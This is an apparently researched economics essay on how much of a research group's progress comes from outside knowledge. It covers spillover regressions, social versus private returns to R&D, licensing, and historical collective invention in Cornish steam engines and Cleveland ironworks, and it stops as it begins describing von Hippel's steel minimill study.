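# How much of a research group's progress comes from outside knowledge, and when an advance stays local

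## Knowledge spillovers and the question of where progress comes from

A knowledge spillover is a gain that one group gets from another's research without paying its full value. The group may be a firm, a university laboratory, a country or a small team of engineers. The gain may come from reading a journal article, taking apart a rival's product or talking with a former colleague. Economists have written about such gains since the nineteenth century, mostly because they affect how much research private firms will pay for and whether laggards catch up with leaders. Nearly every group that does research also draws on the research of others, and it is hard to separate the contributions of the two.

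According to its *Management Report on the Group and the Company*, the German biotechnology company BioNTech began work on a COVID-19 vaccine in late January 2020, tested it in people from April, started the last and largest trial with its American partner Pfizer in July, and had authorisations in the United States, Britain and the European Union by December.

Part of that progress was BioNTech's own. The company came out of the University of Mainz in 2008, with technology that its founders and their colleagues had developed over more than twenty years. It specialised in messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that carries instructions for making a protein to the cell's machinery. During 2020 its scientists used this expertise to develop several vaccine candidates. Small early trials helped BioNTech and Pfizer choose one, and a large trial that began in July, with more than 44,000 participants,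 showed that it worked.

BioNTech bought another part of the technology. Law Insider's *Second Amendment to Patent Sublicense Agreement*, a contract of August 2020, concerns patent rights that BioNTech had held since 2017 through Cellscript, a Wisconsin company. Money due under the deal was ultimately owed to the University of Pennsylvania, where researchers had found how to modify mRNA so that the immune system tolerates it, work that later won a Nobel Prize. It took years to settle how much BioNTech owed. Fierce Pharma's *BioNTech inks settlements with NIH, Penn in COVID-19 vaccine royalty disputes* puts its payments at up to $467 million to the university and $791.5 million to the US National Institutes of Health, mostly in royalties for 2020 to 2023. The university's total royalties from the vaccine had by then reached at least $2 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Penn's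 royalties from Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine grow to at least $2 billion* (2024).

BioNTech got the rest for free. In January 2020 a team led by Zhang Yongzhen in Shanghai posted the new virus's genome online, and BioNTech could use it to design a vaccine. The company could also draw on years of published research on related coronaviruses, in which scientists had already identified the spike protein on the virus's surface as the target for a vaccine.

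The company's accounts do not show how much each part contributed. BioNTech spent €645.0 million on research and development in 2020, of which €359.9 million, or 56 percent, went on purchased services. But a contractor who runs a trial of BioNTech's vaccine supplies labour, and the new knowledge from the trial is about BioNTech's own product. The purchased services also include trial costs that Pfizer paid first and then charged to BioNTech. There would have been nothing to test without the genome, which does not appear in the accounts because it was free.

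### Why ideas can be shared, and only partly kept

BioNTech and every other vaccine maker could use the genome at once because ideas are non-rival, meaning that one user leaves no less of an idea for others. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, built a theory of economic growth on this property and illustrated its effect with a disk drive. A firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive, then makes 100,000 drives a year with one factory and 100 workers. To double its output, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but not a second design. If it had spent 20,000 hours on the design and got a 30-megabyte drive, two factories and 200 workers would produce three times the original storage. Doubling every input, including design time, would therefore more than double the output.

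Let F(A, X) be output, where A is the designs and X is everything rival, such as machines and labour. Then F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X), while F(2A, 2X) > 2F(A, X). If competition pushes the price of a drive down to the cost of making one more, the revenue covers only the factory and the workers, with nothing left to pay the engineers. A firm that expects this will not hire them. Private research therefore requires that the owner of an idea can stop others from using it, at least for some uses or for some time. Economists call a good excludable to the degree that its owner can do this. Unlike rivalry, which depends only on the good itself, excludability also depends on law, secrecy and devices such as encryption.

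Romer argues that technology is partly excludable. In his imaginary example, the inventor of a widget holds a patent, so nobody else may make or sell widgets without permission. But other inventors may read the patent application and use what they learn to design a wodget, and the widget's inventor can neither stop them nor charge them for it. This follows from the patent system itself, which grants a temporary monopoly only in return for a public description of the invention.

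Romer's model represents how much a researcher learns in this second way as a single quantity, Aj, the portion of all existing designs that the researcher can access. A researcher with skill H produces new designs at the rate δ × H × Aj, where δ is a constant. For simplicity, Romer assumes that everyone has access to every design, so that Aj equals the whole stock A, though he remarks that one could make other assumptions about secrecy and property rights. If this large simplification held exactly, no group could know something useful to research that its rivals did not. In practice Aj differs from group to group, and a new design may take a week or twenty years to reach a given group.

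Owners of knowledge cannot fully keep others from using it. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave reasons that have held up well. Passing information on costs very little, so any single buyer can reproduce it and undercut the seller. Using it in production reveals it, at least in part. Employees also take it with them when they change jobs. Katalin Karikó, for example, one of the two scientists behind the Pennsylvania discovery, joined BioNTech in 2013. The law helps only to a degree, because it is hard to say where one piece of information ends and another begins. Arrow imagines that someone discovers, after long tests, that a certain metal resists heat. A patent might make users of that metal pay. But a second inventor who hears the news and tests chemically related metals is using the discovery too. To charge this inventor, and everyone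 who profits from what this inventor finds, patent law would have to be unimaginably complex.

The example matters because research builds on earlier research. Arrow calls information the major input to invention apart from the inventor's talent, and he argues that it is much harder to charge for an idea when the buyer wants to use it for further research than for making goods. If he is right, the owner of an idea has the least control over the uses that most help rival laboratories advance.

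Long before either of them, the English economist Alfred Marshall observed the same thing in manufacturing towns. In *Principles of Economics*, first published in 1890, he wrote that where many people follow the same skilled trade, its mysteries "become no mysteries; but are as it were in the air". Children pick them up without noticing. When one person starts a new idea, others take it up and add their own suggestions, which leads to further ideas. Marshall gave no measurements to support this. Boeri and Silva (2026), in *Marshall at the times of Marshall*, tested it on British censuses from 1851 to 1911. They compared the wording of patents to judge which industries worked on similar technology, and found that such industries settled near each other. Similarity of technology mattered more than buying and selling between the industries. This evidence fits Marshall's account but is indirect,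 since it shows where businesses were located, not who learned what from whom.

Because ideas are non-rival, everyone could use the same idea at once, but this does not guarantee that it will reach them. Keller (2004), in *International Technology Diffusion*, lists obstacles that may remain even when sending a file costs nothing: the inventor may spend money on secrecy, a patent may bar use, and the receiver may lack the skills to make the technology work. Romer points out that skills are harder to copy than designs, since teaching a second person to add costs as much as teaching the first, while copying a blueprint costs almost nothing.

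### Four things that look alike

When two firms improve at about the same time, knowledge may have spilled over, as people readily say, but three other things can produce a similar pattern.

One is trade in ideas, the deliberate exchange of knowledge for money or for other knowledge. BioNTech's royalties to Pennsylvania are an example, while what its chemists learned from reading Pennsylvania's published articles is a spillover. A licence that costs less than it is worth to the buyer involves both, because the buyer pays for part of the gain and gets the rest free. Keller concedes that the paid and unpaid parts are often hard to separate.

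Griliches (1992), in *The Search for R&D Spillovers*, complained that economists were using "spillover" for two distinct things. Computers became far better during the twentieth century, and competition kept their makers from charging for all of the improvement, so every industry that bought computers gained from research it had not paid for. Griliches thought this gain showed only that price statistics had missed the improvement, and did not count it as a real knowledge spillover. True spillovers, in his sense, are ideas that one industry's research teams borrow from another's results, even if the two industries don't trade. Makers of cameras and makers of scientific instruments, for example, may buy little from each other and still learn a good deal. Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen (2009), in *Measuring the Returns to R&D*, use the word for both, and call the gain from underpriced goods "pecuniary"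 and the gain from knowledge "non-pecuniary". The distinction matters when asking whether a follower can catch up, because a cheap computer makes a laboratory more productive without teaching it how to build computers.

Independent rediscovery involves no transfer between the two groups. Moderna, an American company, also started from the published genome in January 2020, and US regulators authorised its mRNA vaccine one week after BioNTech's, too soon for either company to have copied the other. Both had drawn on much the same earlier knowledge and reached much the same result. Arrow argued that when several people invent the same thing at once, it shows how much of each invention came from information already in circulation. The difference between rediscovery and copying lies in what the second group would have achieved if the first had kept its work secret. If the second group would have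 achieved the same thing a month later, secrecy would have gained the first group a month.

Finally, a rival's research can reduce a firm's profits even when the firm learns from it. Suppose a competitor's work teaches a firm something worth €5 million a year, while the competitor's new product takes away €8 million of the firm's annual profit. The firm ends up €3 million a year worse off, and an analyst who looks only at profits will wrongly conclude that it learned nothing. Studies of how much firms gain from each other's research have to separate what a firm gains in knowledge from what it loses to competition.

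### Outside share, time lead and capability lead

The outside share is the fraction of a group's progress over a period that rests on knowledge first produced elsewhere, whether or not the group paid for it. This share can depend on which improvement is counted first, and neither order is the correct one. Suppose a laboratory goes from 100 to 300 samples a day over a year because its own process improvement multiplied output by 1.5 and a technique from a published article multiplied it by 2. If the laboratory's improvement is counted first, it accounts for the rise from 100 to 150, which leaves 150 of the 200-sample gain, or 75 percent, to the article. If the article is counted first, it accounts for the rise from 100 to 200, or 50 percent of the gain.

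Economists usually get round this with logarithms. The standard equation in Hall and colleagues' survey multiplies labour, capital, a firm's own knowledge and external knowledge, each raised to a power, so taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of their contributions. For the laboratory, this gives an outside share of log 2 / log 3, or about 63 percent, regardless of the order of counting.

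That number can differ from what the laboratory would lose if it were cut off from outside knowledge. The loss might be smaller, because the laboratory would have found the technique itself some months later, or larger, if the laboratory's own improvement depended on the technique. For example, BioNTech's skill with mRNA would not have produced a COVID-19 vaccine in 2020 if nobody, including BioNTech, had sequenced the virus's genome.

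The distance between groups can also be measured as a capability lead or a time lead. The capability lead is how far the leader's present level exceeds the follower's, as a ratio or in units of whatever they are trying to improve. The time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. Suppose one firm's chip performs 200 operations in the time a rival's performs 100. The capability lead is a factor of two. If the rival doubles its chip's performance every year, the time lead is one year. If the rival can buy the leader's chip, study it and double its own chip's performance in three months, the time lead is three months, although the capability lead is unchanged.

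The same delay can also correspond to very different gaps in performance. If a follower is six months behind in a field where performance rises by 5 percent a year, the leader is ahead by about 2.5 percent, which few customers would notice. If performance doubles every month, the leader is ahead by a factor of 64. A rival that copies everything six months late therefore competes closely in the slow field but hardly at all in the fast one.

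Whether other groups soon acquire one group's sudden advance depends partly on the leader, who may hide the advance, sell it, or reveal it simply by using it. It also depends on the followers, who may be unable to make the advance work even after seeing it, or may have been about to find it themselves. The leader's speed matters too, because the leader keeps moving while the others try to catch up. The question is best known from a dispute that began in 2008 over whether a single AI project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world, but it applies equally to a chemical firm with a new catalyst or a country with a new engine.

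## How much firms gain from each other's research

Economists first estimated these gains by studying one innovation at a time. In 1958 Griliches totalled what public and private researchers in the United States had spent on hybrid corn and compared it with the value of the larger harvests. The benefits were about seven times the cost, which worked out to a return of roughly 40 percent a year, though many readers took it to mean 700 percent a year. Edwin Mansfield and colleagues made similar calculations in 1977 for 17 industrial innovations. The median private return, which goes to the firm that pays for the research, was 25 percent a year. The median social return, which also counts the gains to everyone else, was 56 percent.

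Case studies like these over-represent successes, because few people calculate the return on a failed project. Much of the social gain they measure also goes to customers through lower prices, so it is a poor measure of what other researchers learned. Economists who wanted to measure that learning separately used data on many firms.

### From a production function to a spillover pool

Griliches (1998), in *Issues in Assessing the Contribution of Research and Development to Productivity Growth*, an article that first appeared in 1979, set out the equation on which most later studies build. A firm's output Y depends on its ordinary inputs X, such as labour and machines, on its own knowledge K, and on the knowledge of its whole industry, Ka:

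Y = B × X^(1−γ) × K^γ × Ka^μ

B is a constant. The exponent γ is roughly the percentage by which output rises when the firm's own knowledge grows by 1 percent, and μ is the corresponding percentage for the industry's knowledge. Economists call such numbers elasticities. Nobody can observe knowledge directly, so economists use a firm's accumulated research spending in its place, writing off older spending as it goes out of date.

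Suppose γ is 0.1 and μ is 0.2. A firm that adds 10 percent to its own knowledge then produces about 1 percent more. If every firm in the industry does the same, Ka grows by 10 percent too, and each firm produces about 3 percent more. The additional 2 percent is the spillover.

Economists cannot estimate μ by comparing firms within one industry, because in this equation those firms all draw on the same Ka. They need to compare firms that have different amounts of outside knowledge available. Griliches therefore proposed a separate total of outside knowledge for each firm or industry, in which others' research counts for less the more distant their technology is. That distance was hard to define. Griliches asked, for example, whether leather is closer to food or to textiles.

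Jaffe (1986), in *Technological Opportunity and Spillovers of R&D*, answered with patents. Patent offices sort inventions into technology classes, so a firm's patents give a rough map of the fields in which its researchers work. Let Ti be the list of firm i's patent shares, class by class. The closeness of two firms is

closeness = (Ti · Tj) / (|Ti| × |Tj|)

Closeness is a fraction. Its numerator is the sum, across all classes, of the product of the two firms' shares. Its denominator is the product of the lengths of the two lists of shares, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared shares. Closeness is 0 for firms with no class in common and 1 for firms with identical shares.

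Suppose firm A has 60 percent of its patents in lasers and 40 percent in lenses, while firm B has half in lenses and half in software. Their shares in lasers, lenses and software are (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.5). They overlap only in lenses, so the numerator of the closeness formula is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. The denominator is the product of the two lists' lengths, √0.52 × √0.50, or about 0.510. Closeness is 0.20 / 0.510, or about 0.39. A's spillover pool is the sum of other firms' research weighted by closeness, so if B has accumulated $100 million of research, it adds about $39 million. If firm C has $50 million of research and the same mix of patents as A, it adds the full $50 million, bringing A's pool to about $89 million.

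The $89 million pool measures how much related research goes on around A, not how much A has gained from it. A regression is then needed to test whether firms with growing pools do better. The pool is a crude measure in ways that matter for catching up. It treats closeness as the same in both directions, so a dollar of the leader's research adds as much to the follower's pool as a dollar of the follower's research adds to the leader's. Firm size also distorts the measure. Griliches remarked that a small, specialised computer firm probably benefits from some of IBM's research, but much less than IBM's total spending would imply.

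Jaffe found that firms with larger pools of outside research produced more output and more patents, as one would expect if they were learning from their neighbours. He also found that the pool lowered their profits and stock-market values.

### Learning from neighbours and losing business to them

A firm's technological neighbours are often its competitors too, which may explain the negative effect. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, aimed to separate the benefit of learning from other firms' research from the harm done by competitors' research. They studied 705 firms on American stock markets from the early 1980s to 2001. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, restated the method and applied it to 1,985 firms, with patent data to 2006 and all other data to 2015.

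Both teams measure how close firms are in technology, using patents as Jaffe did, and in the market, applying the same formula to each firm's sales across several hundred industries. Each firm therefore has a technology pool and a rivalry pool. A maker of hospital scanners and a maker of airport scanners may patent in the same classes but never compete for a customer, while two toy companies may compete for the same customers with unrelated technologies. Such pairs let the regression estimate the effects of learning and lost business separately. In the larger sample, the correlation between the two pools (in logarithms) is 0.43, low enough to separate them.

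If the method works, a larger technology pool should raise a firm's market value, patents and productivity. A larger rivalry pool should lower its market value but not change its productivity, since losing a customer does not make a factory less efficient. The table shows the percentage change in each outcome associated with a 1 percent larger pool. Patents that later patents cite often get more weight.

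| Outcome | Technology pool, 705 firms | Rivalry pool, 705 firms | Technology pool, 1,985 firms | Rivalry pool, 1,985 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market value relative to physical capital | 0.381 | −0.083 | 0.324 | −0.086 |
| Patents | 0.417 | 0.043 (not significant) | 0.284 | −0.079 |
| Productivity | 0.191 | −0.005 (not significant) | 0.236 | −0.010 (not significant) |

The results for market value and productivity match the prediction in both samples, but the negative effect of rivals' research on patents in the larger sample does not. Lucking and colleagues suggest that firms have less reason to patent when competitors do more research.

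### Fertile fields and secret research

Firms in one field may also do well at the same time because the field has new opportunities. Suppose university physicists discover a better semiconductor material. Every chip firm then does more research and earns more from it, even if none of them learns anything from the others. Each firm's pool of outside research and its output rise together, so a regression shows a spillover where there was none. Both teams compare each firm with itself over time and adjust for years that were good or bad for everyone, but neither step removes the effect of a boom in a single field.

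Economists address this problem by looking only at changes in research that follow from changes in tax. American states and the federal government give firms tax credits for research, and have changed them at different times. The tax price of research is (1 − credit − tax rate) / (1 − tax rate). With a tax rate of 25 percent and no credit, the price is 1. A credit of 7.5 percent lowers it to 0.675 / 0.75 = 0.90, so research becomes 10 percent cheaper. The price differs between firms because their laboratories are in different states, which economists infer from the inventors' addresses on the firms' patents. For each firm, they combine the tax prices faced by its technological neighbours, the firms working on similar technologies, to predict how much research those neighbours do. If the firm's output rises after research gets cheaper for its neighbours, a discovery that prompted more research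 across the whole field is a much less likely explanation.

When Lucking and colleagues did this, the effect of the technology pool on market value fell by two-thirds, from 0.324 to 0.102, and was barely distinguishable from zero. They suspect that good news about a technology raises both share prices and research spending. The effect on patents hardly changed, at 0.269, and the effect on productivity rose slightly, from 0.236 to 0.287. Common opportunity therefore seems to explain much of the effect on share prices, but not the effect on productivity. The internet boom fits this explanation, since between 1995 and 2004 the pool's effect on market value was 48 percent above its late-1980s level, while its effect on productivity barely changed.

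The tax method also has weaknesses. A state may introduce a credit because its industry is already booming. The measured gain may also come partly from buying better components at a low price from a neighbour whose research became cheaper, rather than from learning from that research. Bergeaud, Guillouzouic and colleagues (2025), in *From Public Labs to Private Firms*, instead studied a multibillion-euro French programme that financed clusters of academic research. They estimate that each euro spent on academic research led to another €0.81 of private research. This is good evidence that research in one place causes change in another, although it covers the effect of public laboratories on firms and measures the firms' spending rather than their results.

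Another objection is that patents miss whatever firms keep secret. This does limited damage because the method uses patents only to estimate how a firm's research is divided among fields. The amount of research comes from the firm's accounts, which include secret work. All of a firm's research therefore counts even if it patents only one invention in ten, provided those patents reflect its mix of work. The method misjudges that mix when secrecy varies by field. For example, a drug company that patents its molecules but hides its production methods will look less similar to a chemical company than it is. Firms that never patent drop out of the sample.

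Jaffe's formula also doesn't count related work in different patent classes. Bloom and colleagues therefore made a second version, in which two classes are close if the same firms often patent in both, as with computer processing and computer input and output. In the larger sample, this raised the estimated effect on productivity from 0.236 to 0.269, so Jaffe's formula probably misses some of what firms learn from each other.

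Instead of using patents, other economists compare firms' research fields or the qualifications of their staff, or ask firms where they get their information. Hall and colleagues describe a British study that took the last approach, by Crespi and colleagues (2008). It found that information from competitors, suppliers and other plants in the same company group accounted for half of the growth in total factor productivity, which is output relative to all inputs combined. That half includes knowledge from inside the company as well as outside, because the other plants belong to the same group.

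Secrecy also slows the spread of knowledge. Griliches expected spillovers to take longer than the effects of a firm's own research, and was sceptical of studies that found them almost at once. Lucking and colleagues relate each year's output to the previous year's pool. That pool includes research from many earlier years, but the estimates cannot show whether a given discovery took one year or ten to reach a neighbour.

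### Private and social returns

Lucking and colleagues convert elasticities into returns by calculating what one more dollar of research yields. In their sample, the median firm's annual output is 2.345 times its accumulated research. The elasticity of output is 0.015 for a firm's own research and 0.231 for the technology pool. An extra dollar therefore adds 2.345 × 0.015, or 3.5 cents a year, to the firm's own output and 2.345 × 0.231, or 54.2 cents a year, to the output of others. The social return is the sum, 57.7 percent.

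The private return leaves out the 54.2 cents but includes business that the firm takes from its rivals. The team assumes that half of the fall in rivals' market value reflects lost output, which gives 2.345 × 0.5 × 0.086, or 10.1 cents. Adding the 3.5 cents gives a private return of 13.6 percent. About three-quarters of this return comes at the expense of competitors, so that part does not count towards the social return. These calculations assume that all firms are equal in sales, research and links to other firms.

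For the original 705 firms, the social return was 55.0 percent and the private return 20.7 percent. *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018), an earlier version of the study, therefore reported that the ratio of social to private returns had risen from about 3 to 4. The rise mostly reflects a difference between the two samples. The new sample includes many smaller firms, and its elasticity for a firm's own research is 0.015, compared with 0.043 in the original, while the social return is nearly the same. Within the new sample, using economy-wide figures for research and output, the social return went from 64 percent in 1985 to 61 percent in 2015 and the private return from 15 to 18 percent. The ratio on this measure fell from 4.3 to 3.4, so firms do not seem to have become worse at keeping the gains from their research.

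The ratio of 4 is sensitive to the elasticities used to calculate it. In the studies that Hall and colleagues survey, the elasticity for a firm's own research centres on about 0.08, far above 0.015. Studies that follow firms over time tend to find low values, partly because errors in measuring research distort changes more than levels. A pool adds up hundreds of firms, so errors for single firms partly cancel, and outside research may look more important by comparison. With 0.08 instead of 0.015, the ratio would be about 2.5. The same survey finds that most elasticities for outside research lie between 0.05 and 0.09, well below 0.231. With 0.07 for outside research and 0.015 for the firm's own, the ratio would be only 1.5. These alternative ratios are only illustrative, because studies build their pools differently and their elasticities are not directly interchangeable.

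Another doubt concerns how the standard accounting treats the business that rivals lose. Okumura (2026), in *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation*, argues that it overstates the private return by crediting an innovator with that lost output. A firm that has already chosen its most profitable level of output gains almost nothing from selling slightly more, because the extra units cost money to make and push down its price. It gains from a better process mainly by saving on what it already produces. Okumura applied this reasoning to American public firms in 2015, using the 2013 study's estimate of technology spillovers, and found a social return 6.24 times the private return, compared with 2.62 times under the older accounting. The result depends on a model in which firms set prices and output optimally. Arqué-Castells and Spulber (2022), in *Measuring the Private and Social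 Returns to R&D*, find that the gap between social and private returns narrows once they count technology that firms deliberately transferred to each other.

An average can also hide large differences between firms. *Heterogeneous Peer Effects with Endogenous Network Formation* (2026) estimates the effects of making research 1 percent cheaper, after tax, for each of 1,150 firms. The effects are distinguishable from zero for every firm, but the direct effects fall into two separate clusters, so the average describes few firms well.

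Most economists accept that social returns exceed private ones by a good margin, whatever the exact ratio. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* reports high estimates for American federal research outside defence, broadly in line with those for private or total research. If firms in an industry learn a lot from each other, research should have a larger effect in data on whole industries (γ + μ) than in data on single firms (γ), but Griliches found no consistent difference of this kind. He suggested that the two sets of estimates are not comparable because knowledge goes out of date more slowly for an industry than for the firm that owned it. He also worried that researchers might publish mainly the studies that found spillovers, but he had worked with many of these researchers and believed the overall finding.

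### Why the returns do not give the outside share

The ratio of social to private return compares what an extra dollar of research brings to everyone with what it brings to the firm that spends it. It does not measure how much of a firm's past progress came from outside, so a social return four times the private return does not mean that three-quarters of a firm's progress comes from others. If a firm's competitors copy everything it discovers and it learns nothing from them, the social return on its research may be many times the private return, yet none of its progress comes from outside. Assuming that all firms are alike hides this difference, because each firm then receives as much as it gives. The ratio also depends on profits and prices. Okumura's ratio was more than twice the older one, although the estimate of how much firms learn from each other had not changed.

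Calculating the outside share from elasticities also requires the growth rate of each kind of research. Griliches made a rough calculation for an economy in which output per worker grows by 3 percent a year, with elasticities of 0.1 for own research and 0.2 for outside research. Physical capital contributes 0.9 points of that growth. Own research per worker grows by 4 percent a year and contributes 0.4 points, while outside research grows by 5 percent and contributes 1.0. The remaining 0.7 points are unexplained. Outside research accounts for 71 percent of the growth that comes from research, but only a third of all growth in output per worker. Griliches chose optimistic values and warned that the result might be too high.

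If outside research had grown by 1 percent a year instead of 5, it would have contributed 0.2 points, and its share of the growth from research would have been 33 percent. But the elasticities, and therefore the ratio of social to private returns, would have been the same.

The elasticities for the 1,985 American firms imply that, for a firm whose own research and technology pool grow at the same rate, outside research would account for 94 percent (0.231 / 0.246) of the growth that comes from research. If the true elasticity for own research is 0.08, this share falls to 74 percent. It would be lower still for a young firm that is expanding its laboratory much faster than its neighbours are.

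Even these figures leave out some outside knowledge. The pool contains only the research of firms in the sample, so it omits universities. And because the regressions allow for good and bad years, they remove anything that helps all firms equally at the same time, such as a published result that everyone can use. The omission could be large. Hall and colleagues cite Adams (1990), who studied 18 American manufacturing industries. He attributed half of productivity growth to academic science in an industry's own fields, with a lag of about 20 years, and another quarter to academic science that reached it through other industries, with a lag of about 30. Many things rise together over such long periods, so the exact fractions are doubtful, but a study that looks back only a year or two would miss such knowledge.

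## Buying, selling and exchanging ideas

Asking firms is a more direct way to find out how much they get from outsiders. Arora, Cohen and Walsh (2016), in *The acquisition and commercialization of invention in American manufacturing*, surveyed more than 6,000 American firms in manufacturing and services. Among the manufacturers, 16 percent had introduced a product between 2007 and 2009 that was new to their industry. Of these innovators, 49 percent said their most important new product had originated with a source outside the firm.

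Customers were the most common outside source of inventions. Others came from suppliers and from technology specialists, meaning universities, independent inventors and research contractors. The specialists' inventions tended to be worth more than the customers'. The inventions arrived through licences, research contracts, joint projects, takeovers and informal contact.

The 49 percent only approximates the outside share, because each product counts as wholly inside or wholly outside. A coating that a firm invents in its own laboratory counts as inside even if it draws on decades of published chemistry, while a product that the firm spends three years developing from a customer's rough suggestion may count as outside. The survey also leaves out products copied from a rival, since these are not new to the industry. Firms that mostly follow others would presumably have a higher outside share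 than these innovators.

Licences and research contracts are trade in ideas, not spillovers. They are common, which is a little surprising because ideas are awkward to sell.

### Why an idea is hard to sell

Buyers cannot tell what an idea is worth without knowing it, but once they know it, they no longer need to pay for it. Arrow called this a fundamental paradox in the demand for information. He suggested that buyers might rely on the average value of similar information in the past, and so buy the wrong ideas or too few of them.

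Suppose someone offers a chemical firm a secret process that will save it either €10 million or €2 million, with equal probability. Without seeing the details, the firm will pay at most €6 million. An owner who knows that the process would save the firm €10 million, and who could earn €7 million by keeping it and using it, will refuse. If the firm realises this, it will expect only the poorer process to be on sale and offer no more than €2 million. The better process then stays with its owner, even though it is worth €3 million more to the firm.

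A patent lets an owner show a buyer the idea before bargaining, because the buyer may not use it without permission. Owners of unpatented ideas can ask the buyer to sign a confidentiality agreement, but a court may later struggle to decide what the buyer already knew. Reputation also helps, because a buyer who cannot judge an idea may still be able to judge the seller's earlier ones, and a seller who hopes for more deals has a reason not to exaggerate.

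A contract can also postpone payment until the idea has proved its worth. Nuvolari (2001), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, describes how the engineer James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton did this with steam engines. The copper and tin mines of Cornwall, in south-west England, needed engines to pump out water, and had to bring their coal by sea from Wales. The older Newcomen engine wasted much coal by heating and cooling the same cylinder at every stroke. Watt's separate condenser, patented in 1769, avoided most of this waste. Boulton and Watt supplied drawings, supervision and some important parts at cost, and made their profit from an annual royalty of one-third of the value of the coal saved.

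Engineers measured an engine's efficiency by its "duty", the pounds of water it could raise one foot with a bushel of coal. The best Newcomen engine of 1772 had a duty of 9.45 million, and Watt's mature design reached 26 million. A mine that would have burned 1,000 bushels in the Newcomen engine therefore needed about 363 in Watt's, saving 637. The mine owed Boulton and Watt the value of a third of the coal saved, or 212 bushels, and kept the benefit of the other 425. Because the payment depended on the coal saved, the mine did not have to trust anyone's forecast of the savings.

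The mine owners welcomed these terms at first but came to resent them. Someone had to calculate how much coal a Newcomen engine would have burned instead, and the owners learned what they owed only after it fell due. The bills were highest in winter, when there was most water to pump and the mines produced least. Some owners had local engineers build pirate engines and challenged the patent in court, but they lost in 1799, a year before the patent expired.

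### How much of the spillover was really trade

The spillover regressions treat everything a firm gains from its technological neighbours' research as free. If the firm licenses technology from one of those neighbours, it pays back part of the gain as royalties, so the regressions underestimate the private return to that neighbour's research.

Arqué-Castells and Spulber (2018), in *Widgets and wodgets*, set out a way to separate the two channels. They collected records of patent sales, licences, research alliances and joint ventures between companies listed on North American stock markets, and found more than 19,000 links among over 3,000 firms. Their regressions cover 2,049 firms that had acquired technology from others between 1990 and 2014. A firm's product sales depend on its own research G, its spillover pool S, its ordinary inputs X and a new "market pool" M:

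sales = G^β1 × S^β2 × M^β3 × X^β4

M is the total research done by the firms from which this firm acquired technology. The economists use changes in research tax credits, as the earlier studies did, and hold the network of deals fixed so that new deals prompted by a boom do not distort the result. They then credit the seller with part of the extra sales its technology brings the buyer.

They assumed that the seller receives half. For the firms that provide the most technology to others, this raised the estimated private return from 10 to 16 percent a year and the social return from 60 to 66 percent. The ratio of social to private return fell from 6 to about 4, though the difference remained 50 percentage points. For the firms that provide the least, the private return stayed at 10 percent and the social return at 40. If sellers received only a quarter, the largest providers' private return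 would be about 13 percent rather than 16.

Those were early estimates, and the difference also narrows in the 2022 article by Arqué-Castells and Spulber. They find that gains from trade in technology account for about 10 percent of total revenue among the American firms in their sample, and that the older method substantially underestimates what research earns for those who pay for it. Governments subsidise research on the ground that innovators go unrewarded when others use their inventions, but Arqué-Castells and Spulber conclude that some firms collect both the subsidy and royalties.

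These results still show some unpaid learning, since both pools mattered in the early analysis and neither cancelled out the other. But the economists found it hard to detect any spillover from firms that were distant in the network of deals. They considered this the cleanest test because a gain from such a firm is unlikely to involve a hidden payment, so some of what earlier studies called spillover was probably trade.

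The outside share includes bought knowledge, but whether knowledge has to be bought affects how firmly a leader can hold on to an advance. A leader cannot easily stop a rival from learning from a published patent, but it can refuse to sign a licence.

### Sharing with rivals for no money

After Watt's patent expired in 1800, the Cornish mines stopped ordering engines from Boulton and Watt, and for about a decade they also neglected the engines they had. In 1811 a group of mine managers decided to publish a monthly report on the design, operation and duty of each engine in the district. *Lean's Engine Reporter*, named after its first editor, ran until 1904. Anyone could see which engines did best and copy them. Around 1811, the engineer Richard Trevithick built a new high-pressure steam engine and left it unpatented for others to copy.

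Nuvolari quotes an engineer who wrote in 1844 that improvements since 1821 had raised the average duty from 28 million to over 50 million, and the duty of the best engines from 47 million to over 100 million. The changes were so small and gradual that the engineer could hardly say who had made them. Few of them appear in patent records. Cornish engineers took out only 14 of the 873 British steam-engine patents granted between 1750 and 1852, six of them after the reports began.

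The economic historian Robert Allen had already found a similar pattern among ironworks operating between 1850 and 1875 in Cleveland, in north-east England. His paper *Collective invention* (1983) gave the practice its name. Firms that built a taller blast furnace, or blew hotter air into one, described the design and its performance at meetings of engineering societies and in print. The next firm to build a furnace went a little further, so furnaces became steadily taller and hotter and used less fuel per ton of iron.

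Allen found this puzzling, because a firm that helps its competitors cut costs should expect the price of iron to fall, and its own income with it. Perhaps the owners valued fame above profit, or could not have kept the designs secret anyway, or special conditions made openness profitable.

Nuvolari argues that Cornwall had such conditions. Investors divided each mine into shares, usually 64, and often held shares in several mines, so they cared more about the average engine in the district than about outperforming a neighboring mine. Better engines also made the ore in the ground more valuable, as better furnaces did for the iron mines of Cleveland. Mines hired engineers for one engine at a time, and the engineers used the published figures to advertise their skill. Nobody had a theory good enough to predict how a new engine would perform, so engineers had to extrapolate from existing engines,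 and sharing results gave them many more to work from. The memory of Watt's monopoly also made patents unpopular.

Nuvolari credits the reports with markedly faster progress. How much of this was due to sharing is uncertain, because high-pressure steam arrived at nearly the same time and would have improved the engines anyway. The end of Watt's patent does not seem to have been enough by itself, since the engines improved little in the decade that followed.

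Meyer's *Episodes of Collective Invention* adds two more examples of collective invention, American steelmaking from 1866 to 1885 and early personal computers from 1975 to 1985. Bessen and Nuvolari argue that sharing among innovators is not exceptional.

### Favours between engineers

Sharing can also be selective. In the 1980s the innovation researcher Eric von Hippel studied American steel minimills, small plants that melt scrap in electric furnaces instead of making steel from ore. There were about 40 producers, and many competed directly. For the book chapter *Cooperation Between Rivals* (von Hippel 1988), he interviewed managers at the four largest firms, six others chosen at random, and Quanex, which some of the managers had named as an exception.

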